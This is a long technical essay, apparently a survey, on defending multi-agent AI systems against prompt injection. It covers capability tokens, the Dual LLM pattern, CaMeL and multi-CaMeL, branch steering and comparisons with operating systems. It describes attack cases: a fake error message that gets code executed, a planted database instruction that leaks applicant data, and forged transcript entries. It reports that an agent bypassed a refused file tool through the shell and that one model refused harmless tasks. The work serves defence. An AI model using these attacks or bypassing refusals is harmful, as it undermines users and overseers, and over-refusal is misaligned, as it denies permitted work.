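A budget has the same requirement, because the signed token doesn't record how many calls have already been made. If a bank has two enforcement points that don't share a count, a sub-agent with a budget of four can make four payments through each. AgentCap's enforcement point can verify a token's signature without contacting the issuer, but it also looks up the remaining budget and checks whether anyone has cancelled the token.

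Cancelling a token should also cancel any tokens derived from it. Otherwise, the payment sub-agent could keep paying after the department cancelled the orchestrator's token. The enforcement point receives the whole delegation chain, so it can check each token against the list. In tests, the broker in *Delegation Without Trust* refused a token derived from a cancelled one, and AgentCap checks every step of the chain for cancellation. Niyikiza leaves this to a possible later document, in which cancelling a token would also cancel its descendants but not the agent's unrelated tokens.

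The department can make a different choice for each tool. The reader's token permits only opening attachments, so an offline check and a lifetime of a few minutes are probably enough. For payments, the enforcement point already has to keep records so that it can refuse repeated requests, so a budget and a list of cancelled tokens add little work. Cancellation helps only after someone notices the attack, so the payment token still needs a small budget and a short lifetime.

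## How an attack passes between isolated agents

The reader sub-agent may have a fresh sandbox, no bank key and a token that permits only opening attachments, but it still has to tell the orchestrator what the invoices say. If an attacker uses a hostile invoice to control that report, they may be able to get an agent with more authority to make a call that the reader couldn't make.

### A false error message that agents passed along

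*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) gave an early demonstration of an attack passing between agents, using three open-source frameworks and models from 2024. A user asked the system to open a file or web page that an attacker had written to look like an error message. The message said that the only way to view the file was to run it as a program. The sub-agent that opened the file reported this to the orchestrator as an ordinary error. The orchestrator then told a different sub-agent, which could run code, to run the file.

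When the attack started from a web page, it succeeded 45–64% of the time on average, depending on the framework and its method of choosing the next agent. Standard prompt injection texts almost never worked on the same systems. Triedman and colleagues explain that the fake error exploited orchestrators' useful tendency to respond to a reported problem by trying another way.

One agent's refusal didn't always stop the attack. In one run, the coding agent refused to write malicious code. The file-reading agent then wrote some, with a warning not to execute it, and another agent executed it.

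Triedman and colleagues describe this as a confused deputy problem. The success rates are weak evidence about current models, but the attack needed only an agent that could run code and an orchestrator that accepted its sub-agents' reports as true. It didn't have to break any agent's isolation.

### One model plans and another reads

A developer can try to keep hostile text away from any model that chooses actions. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed using two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. If the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the system works like this:

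1. The privileged model asks for the email. The controller fetches it and stores it under the name `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for a summary of `$VAR1`.
3. The controller gives the email to the quarantined model and stores the summary as `$VAR2`.
4. The privileged model tells the controller to show `$VAR2` to the user.

The privileged model receives only the variables' names. An instruction hidden in the email can spoil the summary, but it can't lead the privileged model to call another tool.

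Willison allowed an exception when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed set of categories, because ordinary code can check that it returned one of them and pass it to the privileged model. Any other output might contain the attack in a new form, so the privileged model must never read it. Willison called the design "pretty bad" because it makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and because one mistake that lets untrusted text through undoes the protection.

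The pattern also has a gap, which researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out in 2025. Suppose the user wants to send Bob a document, and the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in the meeting notes. Hostile text in the notes can make that model return the attacker's address instead, and the privileged model will send the document there without seeing the address.

The researchers built a system called CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025) explains how it works in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A planning model turns the user's request into a short program in a restricted version of Python, without seeing any untrusted data. An interpreter runs the program and tracks where each value came from and who may read it. If the program extracts an address from an untrusted email, the interpreter marks the address as untrusted too. A policy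 can then allow the system to send email only to trusted addresses and require it to ask the user about any others.

CaMeL calls these marks "capabilities", but they are labels on data, not credentials that an agent presents to make a call. The fixed program limits which calls the agent can make, and the policies limit which data can go into those calls. Someone has to write and maintain the policies, and the CaMeL paper acknowledges that users may tire of approving exceptions.

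### The database entry that caused an extra email

CaMeL's developers designed it for a single agent. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a system of several agents is secure when each one runs CaMeL.

They set up an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, all using GPT-5.2. The database agent could query a database of job applicants. The notification agent could send Slack messages and emails. The user asked for a summary of the applicants to go to Julie on Slack. In the database, the researchers had planted an instruction to send the applicants' data to an outside email address. The attack then took four steps:

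1. The orchestrator's planning model wrote a program that would get the data from the database agent, summarise it and pass the summary to the notification agent.
2. The database agent's planning model wrote a program with a single query. The result, including the planted instruction, went into a variable that neither planning model saw.
3. The orchestrator's quarantined model summarised the data. The program inserted the summary into a sentence asking the notification agent to send it to Julie.
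4. The notification agent treated that sentence as its user's request, so its planning model read the planted instruction. It wrote a program that sent Julie the Slack message and then emailed the summary to the outside address.

The orchestrator and the database agent ran the same programs with or without the attack. Only the notification agent's program changed, and that agent was also following CaMeL's rules, which let a planning model trust whatever its user tells it. Peters-Gill and colleagues use the term "boundary laundering" for cases like this, where untrusted data from one agent reaches another as a trusted instruction. An ordinary message was enough to pass on the attack, so the notification agent didn't need to inherit any memory from the orchestrator.

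Running CaMeL on each agent still stops some attacks. In an earlier attack called OMNI-Leak, hostile text in public data leads a database agent to query a private database as well. The attack failed in all five trials with CaMeL because the database agent had committed to its queries before the hostile text arrived.

### A proof that securing each agent isn't enough

Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove a general result. They say a system has control-flow integrity if it makes only the calls set out in a plan, and the plan depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. The plan can have branches, so untrusted data may affect which of the planned calls the system makes.

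The result covers systems arranged as a tree, in which each agent calls the agents below it as tools. If such a system has at least two agents and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, it doesn't have control-flow integrity, even if every agent has it individually.

The proof assumes that for any tool an agent has, some user request makes the agent call that tool and return the result. It also assumes that for any two tools, some request makes the agent call one and use its result in a call to the other. Calling a sub-agent counts as using a tool.

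Now take an agent $A$ with a tool $T$ that returns untrusted data:

- If $A$ has a sub-agent, some request makes $A$ call $T$ and put the result into the sub-agent's instructions.
- If $A$ has a parent, some request makes the parent ask $A$ for the result of $T$, and then put that result into a second instruction to $A$.

With at least two agents in the tree, $A$ must have a sub-agent or a parent. Either way, some agent makes its plan after reading untrusted data.

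Peters-Gill and colleagues call the assumption mild, which seems fair for a general-purpose assistant, since sending Julie a summary of a database is an ordinary request. But the assumption is, in effect, that nothing prevents a tool's result from entering a sub-agent's instructions, and the conclusion follows almost directly from that. A developer could build a system where the assumption is false, for example by having the payment sub-agent accept only the fixed instruction to pay everything on an approved list.

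The result is also limited as evidence of practical danger, because it shows only that at least one request makes the system unsafe. Its test also counts any influence on a plan as a failure, so an instruction that includes an invoice number from an email fails even if an attacker could do nothing useful with the number.

### Separate channels for instructions and data

In the experiment, the call to the notification agent had one text field, so the instruction and the data had to share it. Peters-Gill and colleagues' remedy, multi-CaMeL, gives the call two fields, `message` for the instruction and `variables` for the data. The sub-agent's planning model reads `message` but not `variables`. The orchestrator would send the message "Send the summary to Julie on Slack" and put the summary in a variable. The notification agent's program would then fetch the variable and send its contents.

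The orchestrator's model is told to put any tool output into `variables`, but security doesn't depend on it doing so, because the interpreter refuses any call in which `message` depends on a tool's output. The interpreter also keeps each variable's labels when the variable passes between agents, so that a policy can apply across the whole system.

Each sub-agent's plan therefore depends only on a message from its parent's plan, and this holds at every level up to the user's request, so hostile data can't add a call anywhere in the tree.

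One published test run shows a drawback of multi-CaMeL. The user wanted to invite Dora to Slack and then send Dora and Eve feedback on their websites. With CaMeL on each agent separately, the orchestrator pasted the text of Dora's page, which contained an attack, into its instructions to the Slack agent, and the Slack agent sent a malicious link to someone called Alice. With multi-CaMeL, in a run with a different planted instruction, the Slack agent took no unwanted action, but the orchestrator had written the feedback in advance, without using anything from either site. The feedback praised Dora's "clean design" and informative content, although her page, apart from the attack, had two short sentences, one of them giving an email address. Peters-Gill and colleagues describe the task as completed.

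The program also took Dora's email address from the hostile page and used it for the Slack invitation. An attacker who controlled the page could have substituted another address, and the program would presumably have invited that one. A data policy might have prevented this, but the researchers ran all their tests without data policies. They reasoned that any particular set would be arbitrary and would affect the results.

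### Fewer attacks and fewer completed tasks

To compare the designs, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted the AgentDojo benchmark for multi-agent systems. They divided its tools among two to four specialised sub-agents and added an orchestrator. They ran 949 attacked tasks with each model in each design, and measured task success separately on 97 tasks without attacks.

| Model | Successful attacks: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
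|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

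Every attack that got past CaMeL on the separate agents involved boundary laundering, and multi-CaMeL stopped them all. But there were only about nine such attacks in 4,745 attempts, so the AgentDojo benchmark gives little evidence that multi-CaMeL's extra protection matters much in practice. AgentDojo's attacks were originally for single agents, and an attacker who knew how the agents exchanged messages could probably do better. The job-applicant experiment is better evidence because the researchers built its attack to cross from one agent to another.

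GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without protection, so on this benchmark multi-CaMeL lowered its task success by 20.6 percentage points with no security benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating this result as immunity. The benchmark's attacks don't adapt to the model, and a large public competition produced successful attacks against every leading model tested.

The paper calls the additional performance loss from multi-CaMeL modest for the strongest models. This fits Fable 5, which lost one point more than it did with CaMeL on each agent, but seems less accurate for GPT-5.5, which lost another 7.2 points. Fable 5 also refused many harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. On the 45 tasks without refusals, it completed 91.1% without CaMeL and 84.4% with either CaMeL on each agent or multi-CaMeL.

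Average success on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, fell from 79.5% to 57.9% with CaMeL on each agent and to 54.7% with multi-CaMeL, so most of the loss came from CaMeL itself.

Most failures happened because the agent had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can call another tool when it discovers it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program allowed for that. Sometimes a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates instead, and the orchestrator's program continued without accounting for the change.

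### Steering an agent down a planned branch

A fixed plan can still include a harmful path. Suppose the orchestrator's program pays an invoice if the reader returns a match with an order, and otherwise asks a person. Hostile text in the invoice can't add a payment to this program, but it may be able to trigger the existing one by making the reader return a match.

*CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) named this attack branch steering. It studied agents that operate a computer through its screen, where an attacker's fake button might mislead the model that looks at the page. Peters-Gill and colleagues accept that multi-CaMeL doesn't prevent branch steering, because every call still belongs to the plan.

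*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) tested branch steering in 74 attack set-ups. The attack succeeded 87.8% of the time against a CaMeL-style agent and 90.5% of the time against an ordinary agent with no separate planner. So a fixed plan gave almost no protection against attacks designed to exploit its branches.

Their own system, COBRA, sets limits on each branch before the agent reads anything untrusted. The limits specify which sites and tools the branch may use and which values it may send. Proxies outside the model check each web request and tool call against the current branch's limits. COBRA stopped every attack in the benchmark, and when there were no attacks, it kept 97% of task success. The same researchers designed the benchmark, partly to test COBRA's components, so attacks from other sources are a harder test.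 On four other benchmarks, COBRA blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks.

COBRA doesn't check whether a branch's condition is true, and it doesn't count repeated calls. If the user's permission depends on a fact that only untrusted data can establish, COBRA is supposed to ask the user before it starts. For the invoice program, it would have to ask someone whether the invoice matches the order, which is the work the department wanted to hand over.

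Multi-CaMeL's interpreter can also miss some ways one value depends on another. Suppose a program sets `status` to "genuine" and changes it only if an email contains the word "overdue". If the word is missing, the interpreter may still treat `status` as trusted, although the email's author determined its value. The guarantee also covers only trees of agents, not agents that message one another freely, write to shared memory, or keep a conversation going between calls from different parents.

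### A token for Slack and Julie only

A capability token could have stopped the extra email without tracking any data. Suppose the company had issued the notification agent's token based on the user's request, before any agent read the database. The token would have permitted only the Slack tool, with Julie as the recipient, so the enforcement point would have refused the agent's attempt to send the email.

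The token can't specify the wording of the message, because the company issues the token before anyone knows what the summary will say. The planted text could therefore make the agent tell Julie that the best applicant has withdrawn. The tool and the recipient would both be correct, so the enforcement point would allow the call.

| What the planted text tries to cause | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL, no data policies | Token for Slack and Julie only |
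|---|---|---|---|
| An email to an outside address | Succeeded in the experiment | Blocked | Blocked |
| A false Slack message to Julie | Possible | Possible | Possible |

A data policy wouldn't easily solve this either. The whole summary comes from the database, so a rule against sending untrusted text to Julie would block the task along with the attack.

The false message matters more if another agent acts on it. An agent that reads Julie's messages might have a much broader token than the notification agent. After Anthropic's phishing exercise, staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, and someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack. Anthropic added a marker to the thread so that staff would notice if an agent picked up the prompt.

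Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, tested the difference between stopping a tool call and stopping a model from accepting a false claim. In their tasks, a model read a claim, for instance that a manager had approved an expense, and could then ask a tool to pay. When the proof of approval was invalid, Nemotron asked for the protected action in 52.1% of trials and Llama in 54.2%. The tool checked the proofs with ordinary code and refused all of these requests. But in a separate test with one model, a false claim could pass the check if a compromised signer supplied a valid proof. Requiring two of three people to sign makes this harder, because the attacker then has to compromise two of them.

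Authentication can also make a false claim more persuasive. When a false claim came with authenticated, delegated authority, Claude and Nemotron chose the protected action 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase was similar for true claims, so the models relied more on the claims without getting better at judging whether they were true.

Paul and Nandy (2026) report a better result for signatures in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*. In a system of six agents, attacks sent through messages between agents succeeded 31% of the time. Limiting each agent's tools to its role left that rate unchanged, which fits the Slack example. Having agents sign their messages cut the success rate to 2.8%. The tests used older models, such as GPT-4o, and a fixed set of attack texts.

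Signatures should stop an attacker from forging a message or impersonating another agent. Paul and Nandy say signatures also stop a compromised agent from hiding instructions in its replies, but such an agent could presumably sign those replies itself. In the job-applicant attack, the orchestrator itself sent the message that carried the planted text, so the signature would have been valid.

### How far to trust a sub-agent's report

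Using a sub-agent to read untrusted material can make an orchestrator less careful. Anthropic warns that an agent opens a new route for prompt injection if it trusts a sub-agent's output more than raw tool results because the output came from "us". An orchestrator might doubt a stranger's email about Halden's new bank account, then accept the same claim when its own reader merely repeats it.

Anthropic treats giving agents different levels of trust as a tradeoff, because it also gives attackers a way to move from a lower level to a higher one. *DelegateGuard* treats any agent that has read tool output, memory or a message as potentially hostile. That covers nearly every agent in a working system, including the orchestrator once it has received its first report, so code outside the agents has to enforce the limits.

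Other systems attach the level of trust to the data. The 2026 survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* groups multi-CaMeL with designs such as SafeFlow, which passes risk labels along a graph connecting tasks, messages and agents. A report from the reader would keep the label of the invoice it came from, however many agents passed the report on.

### Free text and fixed-format replies

Multi-CaMeL hides untrusted data from the planning model completely, which is a problem when the model needs the data to decide what to do. An agent can't fix a bug, for example, if it can't learn anything from the bug report. A sub-agent could summarise the report for it in free text, but the summary could carry an attacker's instructions.

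*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) extends Willison's exception for fixed categories. The quarantined agent can return whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no answers and choices from the developer's list. It can combine several of these in one reply, but it can't send the privileged agent free text. Keeping lists short prevents an attacker from spelling out a message in numbers.

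For bug fixing, the quarantined agent reads the report and returns the type of bug, the likely size of the fix, and the numbers of the relevant files and lines. A planner that never sees the report writes three possible plans. A quarantined judge, which can see the report, compares the plans and returns only the number of the best one. The privileged agent then makes the fix.

Jacob and colleagues tried fixed-format replies on three tasks:

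| Task and model | Successful attacks, ordinary agent | Successful attacks, fixed-format replies | Tasks completed, ordinary agent | Tasks completed, fixed-format replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping, GPT-4o | 31.7% | 0% | 21.8% | 22.4% |
| Scheduling meetings, GPT-4o | 63.0% | 0% | 90.0% | 91.0% |
| Fixing software bugs, GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 0% | 68.3% | 45.0% |

When a few numbers or time slots contained what the agent needed, it completed as many tasks with the format as without it. Bug reports often explain the problem in ways that don't fit into categories and line numbers, and the agent completed about a third fewer bug-fixing tasks with the format. The bug-fixing format also took considerable testing to design.

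A fixed format stops instructions from passing between agents, but Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still lead the quarantined agent to return false values in the correct format. Their shopping agent has some protection because it takes the median score from all of a product's reviews, so one hostile review usually makes little difference. The median helps only when there are several independent sources.

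Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, use fixed-format replies for a different purpose, to preserve an agent's permissions. In systems that label data, an agent that reads something untrusted may lose permission to take sensitive actions for the rest of its task. In APPA, a temporary child agent reads the material and returns a value in a fixed format, so the parent keeps its permissions. No attack succeeded in 1,320 protected test runs. Kravchenko and colleagues state that a malicious child can still choose a false value that the format allows, so they leave the developer to decide explicitly whether to trust that value.

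In the invoice system, the reader could return a supplier from the company's list, an amount and a due date. It doesn't need to return a bank account number, since the payment tool looks that up in the company's records. The amount has to come from the invoice, so a hostile invoice could still change it from €420 to €480 unless ordinary code compares the amount with the original order.

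## How far the comparison with operating systems holds

People have been working out how to confine programs since the 1960s. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* argues that well-established techniques could fix many of the weaknesses in current agents. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) favours the same principles, but finds that several of the assumptions behind them don't hold for agents.

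### The parts that correspond

| Operating system | Agent system | What carries over | What doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process (a running program) | Sub-agent | A parent can start a child in a separate environment with fewer permissions | A process runs fixed code, but a sub-agent may follow any text it reads |
| Address space (the memory a process can use) | Context | It holds working data, and each sub-agent can have its own | The processor can refuse to run data as code, but a model reads instructions and data together |
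| System call | Tool call | The requester asks, and other software acts or refuses | A system call has a precise specification, but ordinary language often describes what a tool does |
| Kernel | Enforcement point | The check runs outside the component it checks | The processor forces programs to go through the kernel, but an agent may have a way around the enforcement point |
| File descriptor | Capability token | The holder can use certain things and pass that permission on | A descriptor refers to one open file through a table in the kernel, but a token is data that describes a range of calls and that anyone who sees it can copy |

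Researchers disagree about what the model corresponds to in this comparison. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* compares it to a user, while *Ring-0 by Default* compares it to the processor. Comparing it to a user seems more helpful for security, because an operating system has to rely on its processor but should stay secure even if someone tricks a user.

When memory runs short, an operating system can move part of a program's memory to disk and later bring it back unchanged, but agent software often summarises a full context, and the summary may leave out a restriction the user set at the start. Steinder and Franke (2026), in *Towards an Agent Operating System*, point out that a fact from step 1 may be critical at step 19, and that no established theory can predict which text an agent will need.

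*Ring-0 by Default* checked current agents for 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 worked in essentially the same way, and 65 were missing. Four of the 11 were protections, including sandboxing, and all four sat between the agent and its host rather than inside the agent. The totals are approximate because most of the judgments are based on documentation and design rather than experiments.

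### Four agents and nine protections

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* examined OpenClaw and three similar agents. IronClaw is a rewrite focused on security, Nanobot has a very small codebase, and NemoClaw, from Nvidia, runs OpenClaw inside a restricted container.

The researchers looked for nine protections:

- a narrow, fixed interface to files and devices
- process isolation
- sandboxing
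- separate permissions for each application
- network filtering
- programming languages that prevent memory errors
- a small trusted core
- logs that an attacker can't alter
- data execution prevention, which stops a computer from running data as code

None of the four agents had process isolation. On an ordinary computer, each program that a script runs has its own memory and passes on results only through explicit channels. If the first program reads a protected file, the second doesn't receive the contents unless the first sends them. The agents instead put every tool's results into one shared context. They had no deliberate policy for keeping one tool's data from another, although summarising the context sometimes separated the data by accident. The researchers think such a policy is feasible and that each tool call could have a fresh context containing only the data it needs.

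They then tried 16 attacks and counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts. All 16 worked on OpenClaw, 11 on NemoClaw, and seven each on IronClaw and Nanobot, although a few didn't apply to the last two. On every agent, one user could retrieve a secret that another user had told the agent.

Sandboxing did much better. Attempts to overwrite the agent's code, read secrets from its environment and collect stored credentials all failed against the three agents that used it. This is good evidence for the comparison, because a protection designed for ordinary programs worked for agents without any change to the model.

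Most of these tests used the open model Qwen 3.5. When the researchers repeated the same attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only five worked. They didn't adapt the attacks to the new model, so a determined attacker might do better. Still, the choice of model clearly affected the results on an agent with few other protections.

### Five boundaries where isolation can fail

Jing and colleagues state what should hold at each of their five boundaries:

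- **User and agent:** a user's text should remain a request and not override the developer's instructions.
- **Agent and tool:** a tool should add to what the agent can do without taking over its decisions.
- **Agent and execution:** something should be able to check or block a decision before it has effects.
- **Agent and agent:** one agent's message should not control another without verification.
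- **System and environment:** web pages, emails and documents should remain information and not become commands.

They classify an attack by the first boundary it violates. The false email about Halden's bank account first violates the boundary between the system and its environment, even if the damage appears later, when a payment tool runs.

Each boundary has a contract that limits the trust, authority, capability and state that may cross it, and a crossing is a violation only if it breaks that contract. Operating systems can check authority and capability well because a program's request identifies the program and the resource requested. Trust is harder to check once text has gone through a model. In boundary laundering, for example, the text appears to the next agent to be an instruction from its legitimate user.

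Some operating systems label data by source and track the labels as programs use the data. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that this works poorly with a model because any part of the input could have affected any part of the output. If ten documents go in, every sentence that comes out has to carry the labels of all ten. Before long, every piece of data carries every label, and the labels stop being useful.

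### A processor can separate code from data

A modern processor can mark an area of memory as writable or executable, but not both. If an attacker gets hostile code into a writable area, the processor won't run it. Attackers have found ways to reuse code that is already executable, but the rule doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Christodorescu and colleagues ask whether anyone could build a defence on a version of this rule that only probably worked. If a check is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases it gets wrong.

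Chat software puts markers around text to show whether it came from the user, a tool or the model's own earlier reasoning. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these markers keep the three kinds of text separate inside the model. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, on identical passages with different markers. In a correctly marked conversation, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average 85% probability of being reasoning. The average was 83% when the researchers removed the markers and 85% when they marked the whole conversation as the user's text.

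The wording of the text therefore mattered much more than the marker. In 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate was 2% where the probe measured the least confusion about the source and 70% where it measured the most.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training can't guarantee a complete separation. Their argument covers models that process instructions and data through the same internal representations. Let $P_T$ and $P_U$ be the distributions of those representations for trusted and untrusted text. If the two kinds of text are equally common, even the best possible classifier mistakes one for the other with probability

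$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_T, P_U)\right)$$

Here TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. The error is zero only when there is no overlap. Pant and colleagues show that there is overlap at the model's first step, where the same word has the same representation whoever wrote it. They assume there is also overlap at the later steps, which matter more. The probe results make this assumption plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish how often a real attack would succeed.

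Researchers have built partial barriers inside models. *ASIDE* (2025) gives instructions and data different representations from the start. *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses outside software to label each piece of text as trusted or untrusted, and small learned gates then adjust how strongly each kind affects different parts of the model. Against an attacker trained to defeat such defences, the gates cut the highest success rate on one open model from 97% to 10%. With the gates in place, an attacker with full access to the model's internals needed about three times as much computing power to succeed half the time. In the same paper's tests, an agent using ASIDE completed only 10% of AgentDojo tasks.

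The gates can make untrusted text much less influential, but they never close completely, so they don't provide the guarantee that a processor does. The critics of the comparison are therefore right about any design that relies on the model to keep instructions and data apart. Their argument doesn't apply to a check outside the model, and Pant and colleagues explicitly exempt systems in which a separate program authorises tool calls.

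### Permissions that depend on the request

The developer of an Android app can list the permissions it needs before anyone installs it, and a reviewer can inspect the code to see whether the app needs them. An agent has no fixed program to inspect, because the model works out the steps after it receives the request.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a service for managing software projects. Within GitLab, the agent only needs to open that issue and write in its comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the issue, which requires different permissions. The system could clear the agent's context and work out the permissions again, but the agent would lose what it had learned. If the system keeps the context, a stranger's text in that context may influence the choice of new permissions.

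This is a good argument against giving an agent one permanent list of permissions, but a weaker one against capabilities, which Dennis and Van Horn designed so that a program could grant them while running. Nobody can predict which photo a user will upload through a browser either, so the browser gets permission for that file when the user picks it. It is still harder to work out which permissions an agent needs, because the user makes the request in a sentence, which is less exact than picking a file.

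Not every sub-agent has this problem. The invoice reader needs to open attachments every week, whatever they contain, so a developer can set its permissions in advance, much as they would for an ordinary program.

### Requests that don't name an object

A file descriptor refers to one particular open file, but a user who asks an agent to "clean up old records" hasn't named any particular record. Steinder and Franke describe how an agent might take this request as permission for bulk deletion and call `delete_records` with a wildcard that matches every record. The call would be valid, and an enforcement point couldn't detect from it that the user had meant only duplicates.

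Hardy's solution to the confused deputy problem depended on the user supplying a capability for the right file. With an agent, the model must first interpret the user's words to identify the right object. A token that permits deleting only records from before 2015 would limit the damage from a mistake, but the agent could still delete older records that the user wanted to keep.

*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) proposes authorising one specific action at a time, in a fixed format, instead of granting general access to an object. This makes the permission exact, but only after the model has turned the request into an action.

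The gap is wider for agents that operate a web browser with clicks and keystrokes, because a click at a given point on the screen might pay an invoice or close a window. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, a sandbox that checks the resulting web requests, which identify the site and operation involved. So the comparison with operating systems fails while the model is interpreting what it was asked to do, but holds once there is an exact action to check.

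### Confining code without understanding it

Steinder and Franke argue that programs are predictable and that this "makes MMU isolation enforceable", where the MMU is the part of a processor that controls access to memory. This seems mistaken, because the processor blocks a forbidden access regardless of what the code is meant to do, and whether the program is predictable, faulty, random or malicious. Operating systems have long run code that nobody has read, and browsers run scripts from strangers on every visit to a new site.

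*Ring-0 by Default* similarly argues that agents lack protections because agent products have treated the model as a cooperative component from the start, whereas operating systems assume that a running program may be hostile. *AgenticOS* (2026) therefore recommends putting the security boundary in the operating system's capabilities rather than relying only on prompt filters or lists of approved tools.

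As with a credential broker, this works only if the agent has no other route to the same resources, such as the direct connections to tools that *AgentKernel* (2026) warns about. In one test from *Ring-0 by Default*, the file tool in Google's Gemini CLI was set to refuse writes outside the project folder. In all five runs, the model used the command line to write a file there anyway, four times after the file tool had refused. An operating system prevents this by applying the rule to the whole process, whichever tool it uses, so the failure is a reason to copy operating systems more closely.

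Some operating system protections won't work for agents until other weaknesses are fixed. In an operating system, the kernel keeps the audit log, but two of the three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* could rewrite their own transcripts. When the researchers added a forged record in the right format and resumed the session, all three agents loaded it as a message from the user. A failed system call usually returns an error code, but a failed tool call often returns a sentence, which an attacker can fake, as Triedman and colleagues did. Developers can keep the log where the agent can't write to it, and have ordinary software handle errors before the model sees them.

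The comparison is therefore strong on confinement, but operating systems mainly protect programs and users from one another and don't make a program do its job correctly. If a spreadsheet program has permission to change the supplier ledger, it can fill the ledger with wrong figures, and the kernel will save them. An agent with the same permission can do this too, and a programmer can't correct the agent as reliably as a faulty formula.
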